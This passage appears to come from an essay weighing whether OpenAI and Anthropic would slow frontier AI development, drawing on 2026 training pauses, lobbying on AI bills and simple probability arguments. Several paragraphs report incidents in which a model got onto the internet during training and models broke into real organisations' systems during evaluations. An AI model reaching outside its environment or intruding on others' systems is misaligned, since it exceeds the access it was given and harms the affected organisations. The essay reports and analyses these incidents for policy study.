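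OpenAI's two pauses both followed incidents. Axios linked the first directly to the attack on Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. It said it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

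After an incident, even a company with no concern for safety has reasons to stop. It needs to find out what went wrong, and carrying on could bring lawsuits and new laws and drive away nervous customers. In the notation used earlier for costly signals, the incident raises s, the side benefit of acting, perhaps above c, the cost. The pauses show that OpenAI can stop, which some critics might have doubted, and that it will accept a delay of at least 11 days when one of its models has already got online. That is a far larger and more certain risk than those most safety tests are meant to find.

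OpenAI hasn't published what the pauses cost. A company that spent $10 billion a quarter on compute and left half its chips idle for 11 days would waste about $600 million. OpenAI's actual cost was probably much lower, because chips can be switched to other work. The lost time may also have been less than 11 days. Lifland points out that if a company delays its training runs but keeps improving its software, the accumulated improvements can lead to a burst of progress when training resumes.

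A pause in training need not delay the next product either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after it announced the first pause and three days before its chief scientist warned about scaling at maximum speed. Anthropic launched a new model in the same month that Amodei called for a slowdown, according to The Jerusalem Post. Neither company visibly delayed its release when a delay would have made its statements most convincing. The launches don't contradict a call for everybody to slow down together, though, and a company that has already trained a model may think that selling it adds little to the danger.

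OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is the hardest case to interpret. The company announced it during its second pause, when it had stopped evaluating its most capable models, so it may have had no finished product to release. It could also have used the model to speed up its own research while withholding it from customers. To count the decision as restraint, we would need to know when OpenAI could have released the model and what its researchers did with it in the meantime.

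### Lobbying on specific bills

A company may refuse to slow down alone because it would fall behind its rivals. That reason less easily explains opposing a law that would slow its rivals too, so lobbying is one of the better tests of whether a company would slow down if others did.

US federal law requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying and which issues and bills they lobbied on, but not whether they supported or opposed them. A company that spent $1 million to strengthen a safety bill could therefore file almost the same report as one that spent $1 million to defeat it. Letters, draft bills and legislators' accounts are more useful evidence of companies' positions.

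The clearest case from 2025 is SB 53, a California law that requires frontier companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in passing it, when AI regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version. OpenAI wrote to California's governor in August 2025, while the legislature was considering the bill, and asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Granting the request could have spared companies duplicate paperwork, or let them choose the least demanding rules.

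In 2026, the two companies' positions became harder to distinguish. OpenAI's leaders called for limits on the whole industry, even though the company reportedly worked against mandatory state audits. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that he would prefer a formal policy for reporting serious incidents, and the company said it was working on one. Companies can comply with a reporting policy they write themselves much more easily than with a mandatory state audit.

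Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it had supported several state transparency laws and that transparency alone was no longer enough. Yet a draft federal bill it shared with Congress, which later leaked, would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. Given the state laws that would have been lost, Mowshowitz did not find it clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin thought the draft set a very high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

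In a press release, supporting such a bill counts as supporting regulation, even if the bill reduces regulation overall. To score that support fairly, we would have to compare the rules the bill adds with the rules it removes. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, and about a month later he wrote that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Either the draft was a mistake or the criticism changed the company's position, and an outsider who saw only the final position would not have known about either.

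Anthropic also had to retract part of what it told Congress about its own incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and eventually found four cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. To the company's credit, the search was voluntary and produced embarrassing results. But its letter to Congress said the cases were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration", the explanation that gave lawmakers the least reason to act.

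### Why the same conduct can come from different preferences

A company that would gladly slow down if its competitors did and a company that doesn't care about safety may both race while their competitors race. Suppose we at first think a company is equally likely to be either kind. If the first kind races 95% of the time in these conditions and the second kind 99%, seeing the company race lowers the chance that it is the first kind only from 50% to 49%. We would learn little more from years of such observations if the same competitive pressure explained all of them.

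Even a preference that shows up in a company's accounts can be ambiguous. Gan infers from Anthropic's filing that the company sells less computing than customers would buy because it wants to keep the chips for research. This suggests Anthropic values research above immediate revenue, but we can't tell from this whether it wants to advance AI quickly or fears what would happen if a rival did so first.

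In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects to a plan discussed by the blogger Scott Alexander. Under the plan, safety-minded companies would build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Buterin argues that this is in practice the same as openly racing for dominance.

A company that sincerely plans to get ahead and then spend its lead on safety will race at first, and so will one that wants dominance. Their behavior should differ once one of them has a lead. The sincere company would spend most of a six-month lead on safety, while the other would use it to get eight months ahead. But a company can always use the excuse that its lead isn't big enough yet, and no outsider can say how large a lead would be enough.

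Geoffrey Irving argued in September that companies exaggerate how much competition constrains them. He later proposed a trial pause that would end if no other company followed. The affected staff would move to alignment and products instead of losing their jobs. Trying the pause would therefore cause a limited delay, partly offset by better products, and a company that refuses even this can't blame competition for all of its reluctance.

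The events of 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days and Anthropic put off a training run for at least six weeks, and there is no sign that either company lost its place at the frontier as a result. If companies can survive delays of a few weeks, competition doesn't explain why they accept them so rarely, or mostly after an accident. Competition is still a plausible reason to refuse a delay of a year, which is closer to what Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. A delay of a few weeks might also set a company back more than it appears to if it comes just before a breakthrough that a rival reaches first.

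A company's behaviour would be much more informative if it had a clear lead. In the earlier example, suppose the company is a year ahead, and that with this lead the first kind of company would keep racing 40% of the time and the second kind 95% of the time. The chance that the company is the first kind starts at 50%, then falls to 30% if it races or rises to 92% if it slows down. The lead has to be in capability, because a company with the most customers may still be behind in research. To be sure who is ahead, an observer would need to know about unreleased models.

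A competitor's pause offers a similar test. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, other companies could have paused for the same two weeks with little risk of OpenAI overtaking them. None seems to have announced that it would. This is weak evidence against them, because OpenAI was repairing a fault of its own and hadn't invited anybody to join. A company that declined an open invitation to join a pause, verified by evaluators at both companies, would have far fewer excuses.

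In its September measurements, Anthropic wrote that it would expect the figures to shift if companies coordinated on pace. Outsiders could check this prediction if an agreement or law came into force. If Anthropic's safety share then rose well above 6% while capability research fell, that would support the view that competition had been holding back its safety work. If the shares did not change, competition would no longer be a good explanation for them.
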